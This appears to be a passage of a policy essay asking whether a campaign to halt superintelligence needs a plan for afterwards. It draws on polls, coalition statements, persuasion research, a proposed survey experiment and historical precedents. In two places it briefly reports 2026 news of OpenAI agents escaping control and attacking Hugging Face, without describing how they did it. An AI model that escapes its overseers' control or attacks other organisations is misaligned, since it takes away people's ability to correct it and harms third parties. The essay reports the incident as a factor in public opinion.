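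The Future of Life Institute later tested almost the same wording as the statement on 1,004 likely voters, in a poll from 19 and 20 February published as *AI Principles* (2026). 45% strongly agreed with the prohibition, 24% somewhat agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. More voters, 83%, agreed that people must be able to shut powerful AI down, and 14% were unsure. The voters had already answered several questions that contrasted human control with fast, lightly regulated progress, which may have made them more cautious. A campaign on either side could still win over those who were unsure about a ban.

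### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) should have been very hard to write if people who want different futures start arguing as soon as they discuss the future. Its supporters took on much of what Krueger wants to postpone. Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that they drafted the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. It has 33 principles about human control, concentrated power, family and community, personal liberty and corporate responsibility.

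The backers are at least as mixed as the statement's signatories. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bannon, Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader are also backers, as are Krueger, his organisation Evitable, and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI.

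One of the Declaration's principles repeats the October call to prohibit superintelligence, but requires consensus that it *can* be done safely rather than that it *will* be. This condition is easier to satisfy, because researchers might find a safe method that a careless company then ignores.

Most of the other principles would apply whether or not a halt ever happens. The backers want companies to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, test chatbots for harm to mental health and take legal responsibility for what their systems do. They would deny AI systems legal personhood and impose criminal penalties on executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. Some principles come close to choosing a future. They require AI to serve people instead of replacing them, and they ban the design of systems that can improve themselves autonomously, with no condition for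 lifting that ban.

So people who disagree about a great deal can still agree on a fair amount about the future, which weakens Krueger's case for putting the subject off. Several items on his bill of rights, such as protection from manipulation and impersonation, also appear in some form among the 33 principles. The principles don't include his proposal to pay people for their data, and their backers settled for rights to see, correct and delete that data.

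They had an advantage, though, because the people who most want superintelligence, or who would give AI systems rights, were not going to join a coalition called "pro-human". The hardest disagreements therefore never came up. Some of the agreements are also quite vague. Nearly everyone wants the benefits of AI "shared broadly", but Richard Branson and the Progressive Democrats of America, who both endorsed the text, may disagree about how much tax that requires. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that parts of the text on liability and competition would need more detail before they became policy.

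### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark thinks the more important division is between people who want to race and people who don't. The first group, which he calls Camp A, believes somebody will inevitably build superintelligence, because of capitalism or China or weak regulation, so its own company or country should build it first, as safely as it can. Camp B thinks racing is a mistake, either because people would lose control of AI or because those who did control it would become too powerful. He also finds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding safety standards like those for medicines.

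Both camps signed the 2023 statement that Krueger initiated, which described reducing the risk of extinction as a priority but did not call for a halt. Tegmark wanted the 2025 statement to separate the two camps. He offered it to the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies, and none signed.

Some AI safety researchers and commentators objected that asking people to pick a side would polarise a debate with more than two positions. One said the choice left out his own view, which was to try for global coordination, prepare for its failure, and avoid having a relatively responsible developer stop alone.

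Others were glad to see the old coalition split. They argued that people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who are building it may use the same words about safety but are doing opposite things. A useful test for any broad alliance is whether its members support the same act, as they do in the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, even if their reasons differ. People who unite around a word like "safety" can support many different acts, and their alliance may help those who want nothing to change.

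PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI, all in Camp B, oppose the race but disagree about what to do after a moratorium. One advocate answered that the question is moot unless people first coordinate to get a moratorium. This is mostly right as advice to campaigners. Two groups that want different exit conditions can lobby the same senator for a halt this year, and neither will get what it wants if they spend the year fighting each other. The advice is less convincing for the senator, who has to choose between freezing the largest training runs and dismantling chip factories. A freeze would be much easier to reverse, so the choice depends on whether the halt is supposed to end.

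### Is "stop" more popular than "regulate"?

Krueger predicts that people who take the danger seriously will prefer a halt, partly because it is simple. Anyone can understand "stop", whereas many regulatory plans depend on getting technical details right, and mistakes could let dangerous systems through. He also expects that if AI becomes extremely powerful, people will be reluctant to let companies, governments or experts control it, and a halt appears to give that power to nobody. He thinks many people also have reasons to stop that are unrelated to extinction, including job losses and a dislike of seeing humans become obsolete.

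The last reason has good support. In a Bryson Gillette poll, 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% each said the same about concentration of power and the replacement of human decision-making. A campaign that talked only about extinction would ignore fears that are about as common.

Distrust is more of a problem for Krueger's argument. In the same survey, one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. These people may distrust a regulator that decides which models are safe, but they could easily distrust a halt more, because it would also need inspectors and would require governments to buy out or shut down a large industry.

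PauseAI has built a movement around a single demand, that governments pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A single demand has strong practical advantages. A constituent can explain it to a politician in one sentence, and the politician can't satisfy it by setting up an advisory board. An illustrator worried about work and a researcher worried about extinction can also join the same protest. But PauseAI's demand includes two conditions for ending the pause, so we can't infer from its experience whether people would rally behind a halt without any.

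A poll from June 2026 counts against Krueger's prediction, at least for now. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until more research proved them safe. Another was "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety and security measures, including ones to stop AI from evading human control. The third was no regulation of AI systems themselves.

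| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the ban dropped by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated "more than a call for prohibition". That seems right, and it means that a government could draw most supporters away from a campaign for a halt by offering safety rules, whether or not the rules would work.

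Of the voters, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it, and 66% preferred guardrails to a ban, so at least half must have held both views. This weakens one reply Krueger could make, that the voters haven't really taken in the danger yet. A better reply is that the question describes guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control. Anyone who believes that such guardrails exist has little reason to want a ban, but Krueger's central argument is that nobody knows how to make them.

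Support for a halt also depends on where the threshold is set. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Many of these people must also have rejected a ban on anything stronger than today's systems. They may be happy to forbid superintelligence while letting companies improve their current models for a few more years. The Statement on Superintelligence also leaves room for such improvements, so its signatories have not necessarily agreed to the halt Krueger wants.

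Manheim (2026), in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, thinks advocates are creating a needless fight by setting treaties against regulation. National laws can deal with fraud and discrimination, while a treaty is better suited to a race between great powers. Krueger replied that he didn't mean to oppose the two, and that a halt would let countries regulate AI according to their own values without worrying about falling behind. This may be his best answer on different futures. France and Texas could have very different rules for chatbots during a halt, and nobody would have to persuade either to change.

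A reader of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* replied that governments could pass mandatory safety standards in time, whereas support for a hard pause is far from mature. Krueger had deliberately set political difficulties aside in his essay. He claims that a halt would be easier to monitor and enforce than regulation, which could be true even if very few people would vote for one.

### What does a signature cost?

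Even 71,390 signatures are weak evidence that people would put up with a halt, because signing a statement online takes a minute and doesn't require anyone to give up a job, a medicine or a pension invested in technology shares. The polls have the same problem. The AI Policy Institute's question mentioned no downside to either the ban or the guardrails, and respondents could agree with the Future of Life Institute's prohibition without considering what they might lose.

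Signing is risky for some people, though. Someone at a leading AI company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared the effect on his career. Tegmark then invited employees to pledge to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did too. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement said that signing wouldn't harm anyone's career there. Still, the chief executives signed a warning about extinction in 2023 but were unwilling to sign a call for prohibition in 2025, so they evidently saw a difference between the two. Bannon and Rice also took some risk by appearing on the same list, though less than they would by voting to close a data centre in their own state.

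A signature helps even if it asks little of the signatory. Politicians may privately worry about superintelligence but think they would be alone if they spoke up, and a long list of names from both parties shows them that they wouldn't be. That might be enough to start a debate in Congress. But the list is much weaker evidence of how the signatories would behave once a halt required sacrifices, especially if a rival country seemed to be gaining. The AI Policy Institute came closest to testing this when it asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that China might carry on without restrictions. Support was 55%, compared with 71% for mandatory safety testing at home.

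## Does having no plan for afterwards weaken the will to stop?

Krueger would stop putting off questions about what comes after a halt if uncertainty about them prevented the halt. Evidence about how voters and officials behave could settle whether it does.

People who think the lack of a plan weakens the will to stop have several reasons. Officials may want to know what a halt would achieve, voters may want something to hope for, and opponents may describe the plan themselves if nobody else has. It helps to consider these reasons separately, because a plan that satisfies officials could easily bore or frighten voters.

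### What officials would be paying for

Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, argued in July 2026 that officials won't agree to a halt unless they know how people will use the time. A halt might require them to close or buy out a large industry, explain the losses to people whose pensions hold technology shares, and make concessions to China that they would rather save for a trade deal. An official defending these measures will want to say what the country gets in return. "Two more years" is a weak answer, because people can waste two years.

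Governments also like to know how they can leave a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that some people see the lack of agreed exit conditions as a barrier to a deal, and expects countries to prefer an agreement they could leave if their view of the risks changed. But Finke also examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly cover a single country that wants to leave early. Governments have therefore accepted serious limits without first agreeing on the conditions for ending them. It would be harder to win support for an AI treaty, though, because many people are looking forward to better AI, whereas few wanted ozone-destroying refrigerants to return.

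Achiam's point is a good reason to say how the time gained by a halt would be used, but a much weaker reason to choose what comes afterwards. A minister could promise to fund research on controlling AI and a body of inspectors during the first two years. Both people who want superintelligence one day and people who never want it could vote for that.

Krueger could also reply that officials act without a detailed plan when they are frightened enough. In the spring of 2020, many governments closed schools and shops within days, without knowing when they would reopen them. But those governments still had a clear purpose, and told people the closures were meant to keep hospitals from overflowing. Officials could also see the hospitals filling up, whereas nobody can show them an AI catastrophe in progress.

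Another reply is that the AI companies have no plan either. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the idea that people will end up letting AI systems take charge. He thinks most company leaders know the public doesn't want this but have nothing better to offer, and he sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan". If he is right, an official who demands a plan from people who want to stop should also demand one from people who want to continue. But this reply may not help much in practice, because officials can let the companies carry on by doing nothing, while they would have to act to bring about a halt and would be blamed for its downsides.

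### A better future or a slower decline?

The reader who told Krueger that people need a better future to rally around was drawing on Anat Shenker-Osorio, a political messaging consultant interviewed in Anand Giridharadas's book *The Persuaders*. She argues that campaigners should sell a brighter future instead of a gloomy fight. The reader thought "Stop AI" sounded like a promise that everything is bad but might get worse more slowly. He compared it with Joe Biden's warnings about threats to democracy, and contrasted both with Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York, which promised to make the city affordable.

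These examples are weak evidence, because candidates win and lose for many reasons. Democrats also did better than most forecasters expected in the 2022 midterms, when Biden was giving those warnings. And candidates have to govern if they win, so voters have good reason to ask about their plans for the next four years. Voters may not expect a plan from a campaign to ban something. For example, someone can sign a petition against a waste incinerator without saying how the town should use the land.

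Still, a halt would affect medicine, jobs and much of the stock market, whereas an incinerator affects one site. The reader suggested first deciding what AI should do, then stopping whatever doesn't fit. This would give campaigners something cheerful to talk about, but it would also immediately raise the subject that divides them, because an actors' union and a researcher who hopes for safe superintelligence would want AI to do very different things.

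One way around this is to describe a good life during the halt. People could keep the AI tools they find useful, companies could go on developing specialised models for medicine, and parents could worry a bit less about what their children will do for a living. People can want these things without agreeing on the long-term future. Campaigners for a milder halt could use this picture, but Krueger can't easily do so, since he wants to remove the advanced chips that today's AI runs on.

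### Steering without a destination

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), thinks governments need to know what they are aiming for before they can regulate AI or respond to events, and that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like". Kokotajlo told him that the AI Futures Project's Plan A was meant as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, voters can ask where it would lead and whether that outcome is at least as good as Plan A.

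Steering does seem to require a plan for afterwards. A government can't tell whether a retraining programme is sensible unless it has some idea of how many jobs will remain. The argument that stopping also requires a plan is less convincing. A government that thinks the next few systems might kill everyone can compare a halt with carrying on, without ranking every good future. People will need a plan when they have to decide how to use the halt.

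Alexander also borrows an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. The events of 2026 partly fit this argument, since news of OpenAI's escaped agents came out in July, but by the end of September there was only a voluntary accord and no halt. President Trump's dislike of regulation explains the absence of a halt at least as well as the lack of a plan for afterwards does.

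Friedman's argument also leaves largely open which plan has to be ready. In the week after a disaster, officials would need a draft law, a list of chip factories and data centres, and a proposal to send to Beijing, but they could probably do without a plan for the 2040s. Krueger has thought about the factories, so the argument counts against him less than it might seem to.

### The price of a detailed plan

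The main reply to all these objections is that a detailed plan gives every faction something to reject. Plan A is a good example, because even its supporters have been careful about how they present it. Alexander says the team kept the division of the galaxies among people out of the main text for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington. He also says he was warned to write "citizen's dividend" instead of "UBI" (universal basic income). The scenario still gives fully aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040. Most of the Pro-Human Declaration's backers would presumably hate this, even if they liked everything the plan proposes for the next three years.

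Krueger could answer that campaigners don't need to agree on one plan. Kokotajlo can publish his, a union can publish another, and an evangelical group a third, while all of them ask the same senator for the same halt. A voter who wants a brighter future can then pick the plan she prefers. Krueger has his own bill of rights, and nobody has to endorse it to join him in calling for a halt.

This is probably the best arrangement for a broad campaign, but it has two weaknesses. An official needs a single text to put before parliament, and five attractive plans don't provide one. An opponent can also pick the least popular plan and say it is what the whole campaign really wants. A parent who only wanted safer chatbots may then have to explain why she is on the same side as someone who would close the world's most advanced chip factories.

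### What opponents would say

If campaigners don't say what follows a halt, opponents can claim it will be permanent stagnation, police inspections of home computers or a world run by China. The available polls suggest that attacks of this general kind do less damage than campaigners might fear. In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland, many Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority chose strict rules, although the survey framed them as possibly giving up America's lead to China.

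However, both surveys were about regulation, and nobody told the respondents that supporters of the rules had no idea when the rules would end. Opponents could easily attack a halt without a plan on those grounds.

The ban's poor showing against safety rules in the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that opponents may do better by offering something milder. When respondents to the same poll chose between local data centres without AI rules and no data centres at all, 57% wanted to ban them and 21% to allow them. When the data centres came with safety rules and job protections, support for the ban dropped to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them.

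These results are evidence against the idea that exit conditions will win enough support for a halt. The ban on more powerful AI already had one, proof of safety, and fewer voters chose it than chose the rules. Perhaps even fewer would have chosen a ban with no end, but the pollsters didn't offer one. Voters may have wanted the mildest option that seemed to deal with the problem.

### Does it matter how a pause would end?

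Pollsters have asked Americans about AI pauses that would end at different points. YouGov (2023) asked about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had just proposed. Verasight asked about one that would last until stronger regulations were in place, in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the bill would also halt advanced AI development until the new regulator existed, and published the results of a Data for Progress poll on the bill.

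| Pollster | Date | Sample | What would end the pause | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Six months go by | 69% | 13% |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Stronger regulations | 67% | 16% |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A new federal regulator | 68% | 25% |

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, in which the pause would last until AI was proven safe, also found just under two-thirds in favour. The pauses in these polls could differ greatly in length. Six months is short, a regulator might take a few years to set up, and proof of safety might never come. If people cared a lot about how a pause would end, we might expect support to vary more between the polls.

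But the polls also differed in date, sample and the kind of AI that would stop, so the effects of these differences could have cancelled out. All of the pauses also had an end, so none of the polls measured support for the halt that Krueger wants, in which people work out the end later. The nearest thing is the Sanders bill's ban on superintelligence, which would be permanent. Including the ban didn't make the proposal unpopular, and 63% of Republicans supported the package despite its progressive sponsors. But Data for Progress asked about the pause and the ban together, so we can't tell which of them people liked. Opposition was also higher than in the other two polls, and the ban's permanence may be one reason.

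Much of this support could also be tentative. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports a survey in which people could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to a pause of at least six months on training systems more advanced than GPT-4. At first, only 24% said yes and about 37% said maybe. After participants looked at news items about the dangers of AI, the combined share rose from 61% to 73%, although one item, from Fox News, lowered the share who said yes. A before-and-after comparison like this can exaggerate the effect, since participants may guess what the researchers hope to hear.

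Adding arguments to a poll question seems to make little difference to support for a pause. Later in April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of its question. Support was 58% with no context, 61% with the argument for a pause and 60% with arguments on both sides. But a single sentence of argument is a weak test, and all three versions limited the pause to six months.

### Fear, hope and remedies

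The closest thing to a test of the objection is a University of Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, who summarises it in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing about AI risk, and the other three each read a different article. The first article was about the danger alone, the second emphasised promising work on reducing it, and the third began with fear and moved on to hope.

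The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause the most. People who felt afraid while reading were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the slogan about brighter futures. If people think experts have the problem under control, they may see less need to stop.

The results for regulation were different. All three articles raised support for a federal AI agency, and the hopeful one had the highest average, though the differences between the articles were too small to rule out chance. Support depended partly on whether people thought regulation would work. Campaigners for a pause might therefore need a different article from campaigners for a regulator.

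The study's author urges caution because she was inexperienced and tested too many things at once. The study also used only one article to evoke each emotion. More importantly, the hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk and didn't tell readers what life would be like after a pause, so we still don't know whether hope about life after a pause would raise or lower support.

A larger British study gives some support to both sides. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed people across the UK in December 2025 for *UK Compass*, with an effective sample of 2,774. Participants listened to recordings of five messages about AI policy and turned a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each one. They also scored each message afterwards, once they'd had time to think.

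The most optimistic message promised that Britain could lead the world in trusted AI. It scored higher than the other messages in the first ten seconds, at 62.5, but lower than the others in the scores afterwards, at 67.1. A message about paying artists and writers for the use of their work scored 75.4, and one about an independent regulator scored 72.7. When the speaker said this regulator could test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, approval rose by 11 to 18 points in every group within about 12 seconds. A specific remedy seems to have persuaded people more than the promise of a good future did.

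On reflection, support for the optimistic message fell by three or four points in two of the groups and rose by ten among people who were already keen on markets and AI, so *UK Compass* overstates the change when it describes support as collapsing. The recordings differed in subject, culprit and remedy as well as tone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hope. The researchers still advise campaigners to start with a positive vision, provided that they go on to say who is responsible and what should happen, but this advice is a strategic judgement rather than a result of the test.

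The message about keeping AI under human control in the long run scored lowest in the dial test. One participant in a discussion group said people could just pull the plug. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about campaigns that focus on extinction. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is and see little connection with their own lives. Their message tests with 1,063 respondents support talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health.

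This suggests a simpler explanation for weak political will. People may fail to rally because they don't think the danger is real or close enough, and a plan for afterwards wouldn't fix that.

The American research company Engagious found something similar in July and August 2026, when it showed messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who also used dials. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. By the second round, the details of OpenAI's escaped agents had come out, including the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), this story was much more persuasive, and many people who hadn't heard it before were horrified.

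The conservatives then grudgingly accepted government regulation. They preferred specific measures, such as an emergency switch to turn AI off, to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Campaigners for a halt should expect to hear such questions about who would run things early. But this evidence comes from small group discussions rather than a poll, and Engagious did not test a halt.

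### "What can I do now?" and "what happens after we win?"

Research on other subjects has much larger samples, but it mostly concerns a different kind of plan. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, with about 27,000 participants in total, on messages that try to frighten people into changing their behaviour. The messages generally worked, and they worked better when they included assurances that people could take the recommended action and that it would help.

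The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations with this addition and 0.21 without it. Roughly, the average person who saw the fuller message would score higher than 67% of the comparison group, compared with 58% for fear alone. The two figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways, but they still give campaigners a good reason to do more than warn of the danger.

What they should add is less clear. A poster that frightens people about lung cancer can give them a phone number and tell them that quitting works, without telling them how to spend the extra ten years of life. A campaign for a halt could similarly tell people which senator to ring, that only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and that inspectors could check on those factories. Krueger can tell people what they can do now without describing the future he wants.

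Quitting smoking lowers a person's risk, but halting frontier AI might only postpone the danger, so whether a halt would work depends partly on what comes afterwards. A campaigner asked about this could propose a research programme or an indefinite halt, but "we'll sort it out later" would probably not reassure the person asking.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear works better for persuading people to do something once, such as getting a vaccine, than for persuading them to keep doing something. This may be a problem for Krueger, who needs people to support a halt for years. Fear might be enough to get a vote through Congress but much less useful for maintaining support by the third year of the halt.

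Climate research suggests the gains are likely to be modest. In a 2024 study, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Gloomy information about the climate raised sharing on social media the most, by 12.1%. But none of the interventions got people to do more of a dull computer task that paid for planting real trees, and several, including the gloomy information, led them to do less.

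The letter result slightly supports making people think about the future, although writing to a future person is not the same as agreeing on a plan for the future. The tree result matters more here, because it shows that a message can increase what people say or share without increasing the effort they make, and a halt would require more than a few minutes at a computer. A survey in which a vision of the future makes people more supportive of a halt doesn't yet show that the vision strengthens political will.

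### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies tests the objection directly. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same halt to every participant and vary only what they say will come afterwards. No one appears to have published such an experiment, though it would not be difficult to run.

All the participants would read that the United States and China plan to stop building more capable AI, with inspectors to enforce the agreement. They would read the same list of costs, including slower progress in medicine and a fall in technology shares, and the same advice on what a citizen can do. The researchers would then give each person one of six endings, at random:

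1. Nothing about what comes next.
2. A statement that people will decide during the halt, and that everyone will have a say.
3. A procedure, such as a review every two years by a named body, followed by a vote in Congress.
4. A test, such as broad agreement among independent scientists that people can control more powerful systems.
5. A future in which people build superintelligence once it is safe and share the benefits.
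6. A future in which people never build superintelligence and keep AI as a tool.

Half of each group would also read an attack from an opponent, who says the campaigners have no idea how the halt will end and would be happy if it never did.

The number of people needed for each ending is roughly

n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / D²

where p is the expected level of support and D is the smallest difference worth detecting. The figure of 7.85 gives the researchers an 80% chance of finding a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If support is around 60% and they want to detect a gap of five points, they need about 1,500 people for each ending, or 9,000 in total. YouGov asked more than twice as many in a single day in 2023. With these numbers, they could also tell whether the attack does more damage to one ending than to another, but only if the damage differs by about ten points.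 To detect a five-point difference there, they would need four times as many people.

The researchers should measure more than support. They could invite participants to send a real message to their representative, and survey them again a month later, after they have forgotten most of the wording. They should also ask some people to choose between the halt and mandatory safety rules, because bans have done badly in that comparison.

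If the second ending did as well as all the others, even after people read the attack, Krueger would be right that people can sort things out later. If the third did clearly better than the second, campaigners would need to settle who decides what comes afterwards and when, but not what the decision will be. The fifth and sixth would show how much support a campaign loses by offering a particular vision. Each might please its own supporters and drive away everyone else. The average could hide that loss, so the researchers would have to ask people beforehand which future they preferred. If the first ending did well until people read the attack, campaigners would know that saying nothing about what comes afterwards is risky even when it polls well.

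A survey of the public would still not test Achiam's claim about officials, so researchers could also put the same endings to state legislators and congressional staff and ask which ones they would defend at a public meeting. Far fewer of them would take part, so the survey would detect only large differences. But a bill needs legislators' votes, and officials may care much more than the public about the third ending.

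## What happened to earlier coalitions that agreed on the first step only?

Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, but governments and protest movements have often agreed on a first step and put off the next one. There are precedents for both sides of the argument. In Antarctica and at the International Whaling Commission, the first step has lasted for decades. Disagreement about what should come next hurt the campaign for an Australian republic, the Republican effort to repeal Obamacare, Brexit supporters and the protesters in Ukraine's Orange Revolution.

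These six cases are included because they are famous and their outcomes differ. They can show how postponing a question works or goes wrong, but not how often each happens. Many coalitions presumably fell apart before taking a first step, and historians have less to write about those.

### Who owns Antarctica?

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlap, and in 1952 Argentine troops at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British landing party. Other countries recognise none of the claims, and the United States and Russia each say they have a basis for making their own, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023).

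Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959 without deciding who owned the territory. Under Article IV, a country that signs does not give up its claim, weaken it or accept anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does in Antarctica can "constitute a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The Antarctic Treaty Text*). A country therefore can't strengthen its claim by building research stations, and doesn't weaken it by building none.

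Putting off a dispute normally helps whoever can use the time to get stronger. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes most of that advantage, at least in law, which is probably why rivals could accept it. It has held since the treaty came into force in June 1961, and every claimant can still tell its voters it has given up nothing.

The governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty agreed on much more than a first step. According to the International Trade Centre's *Antarctic Treaty*, they prohibited military activity, nuclear explosions and the dumping of nuclear waste, and promised to share scientific data. They also let each other inspect their bases. In effect, they settled what the continent would be used for and left open only who owned it, whereas Krueger would leave both questions open for AI.

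Waiting also required little sacrifice, because hardly anyone lived in Antarctica or could make money there. When mining began to look plausible in the 1980s, governments spent years negotiating rules for it and adopted them in 1988. Australia and France then refused to go ahead with those rules, and in 1991 the treaty's members agreed to ban mining instead. Their agreement on a second restriction is encouraging for Krueger, but it didn't require anyone to give up a working industry.

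### The whaling pause

The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, did have a working industry to regulate. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to cut the limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1986 season. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* calls this a "pause" and explains that members could not agree on safe catches because the data were too uncertain, and that they had "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". Some wanted to stop until they knew how many whales they could kill, and others wanted to stop for good. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence are split in much the same way, between those who would lift the ban "once it is safe" and those who would "never" lift it.

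The members dealt with this disagreement by scheduling a review. By 1990 at the latest, they would assess the effects of the decision and "consider modification of this provision", according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. Scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales could safely be taken from each stock. The Commission accepted it in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit. Some members wanted to agree on inspections first, many opposed whaling even where stocks could sustain it, and the limits are still zero.

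The voting rule helps to explain this. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Opponents of whaling needed that majority in 1982 to set the limit at zero, and since then supporters of whaling have needed it to raise the limit. Just over a quarter of the voting members could therefore keep the limit at zero by voting against any change.

The International Whaling Commission's moratorium angered countries that wanted to keep whaling. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium* reported that in June 1989 the Commission refused to let four Japanese coastal villages kill 320 whales, and that Japan's delegate complained of "a lot of suffering". Norway had formally objected in 1982, so the moratorium never bound it, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that allowed it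 to whale. Japan left in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters, though it stopped hunting in the Southern Hemisphere.

Commercial whaling is now a small fraction of what it was, which gives people who wanted to save whales more reason to be pleased than people who voted for a temporary measure. The promised review took place, but the ban stayed. A government that remembers this may ask for more than a promised review before it agrees to halt AI.

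### Republicans against a republic

Krueger could cite Australia as support, because its republicans lost after choosing a model for the republic. In February 1998, 152 delegates met in Canberra to discuss replacing the Queen with an Australian head of state. They backed a republic in principle by 89 votes to 52, with 11 abstentions. They then had to decide how to choose a president. Some wanted a popular election, while others feared an elected president would compete with the prime minister.

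The Parliamentary Education Office's *Republic referendum* explains that the convention settled on a president appointed by a two-thirds majority of Parliament. In the vote, 73 delegates preferred this model to keeping the constitution as it was, 16 fewer than had supported a republic in principle. Another 57 did not prefer it, and 22 abstained.

The same thing seems to have happened among voters. Polls in the 1990s usually found more Australians in favour of a republic than against. But some republicans who wanted to elect the president, such as the former MP Ted Mack, campaigned for a No vote alongside the monarchists. Opponents attacked the proposal as "the politicians' republic". In November 1999, 45.13% voted Yes and 54.87% voted No, according to Electoral Geography's *Australia. Referendum, 1999*. Yes lost in every state and won only in the Australian Capital Territory.

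About 569,000 people, just under 5% of those who cast a valid vote, would have had to switch sides to change the national result. Yes also needed a majority in four of the six states. The split over the model plausibly lost the republicans that many votes, although some people who liked the idea of a republic might have turned against any specific proposal.

Naming a future did divide the coalition, as Krueger predicts, but the republicans could hardly have avoided naming one. A country that removes its monarch needs a way to fill the post, and its constitution has to specify one. The Labor Party later proposed asking voters whether they wanted a republic before choosing the model, but no government has held such a vote. Krueger's task is easier in this respect, because companies can stop building more capable AI without anyone deciding what will replace it.

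### Repeal now, replace later

Republicans in Congress spent almost seven years attacking the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's 2010 health insurance law, before they had the power to repeal it. Brookings' *Why is it so hard for Republicans to replace Obamacare?* (2017) described them as "a diverse bunch" who opposed the law for different reasons. Alice Rivlin, an economist at Brookings, said they "could agree on trashing Obamacare" but had no common basis for designing a replacement.

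In early January 2017, the favoured strategy for repealing the Affordable Care Act (ACA) was close to Krueger's order of events. Congress would vote to repeal as much of the law as it could, delay the end of the most important parts by two years or more, and work on a replacement in the meantime. By mid-January, the Trump administration appeared to prefer passing the repeal and the replacement at roughly the same time, according to RealClearHealth's *Exchange Stabilization Bills Represent New GOP Approach to ACA* (2017). In July the Senate tried both approaches, then a much smaller bill.

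| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2017 | Repeal with a replacement | 43 | 57 |
| 26 July 2017 | Repeal with a two-year delay and no replacement | 45 | 55 |
| 28 July 2017 | "Skinny" repeal of a few provisions | 49 | 51 |

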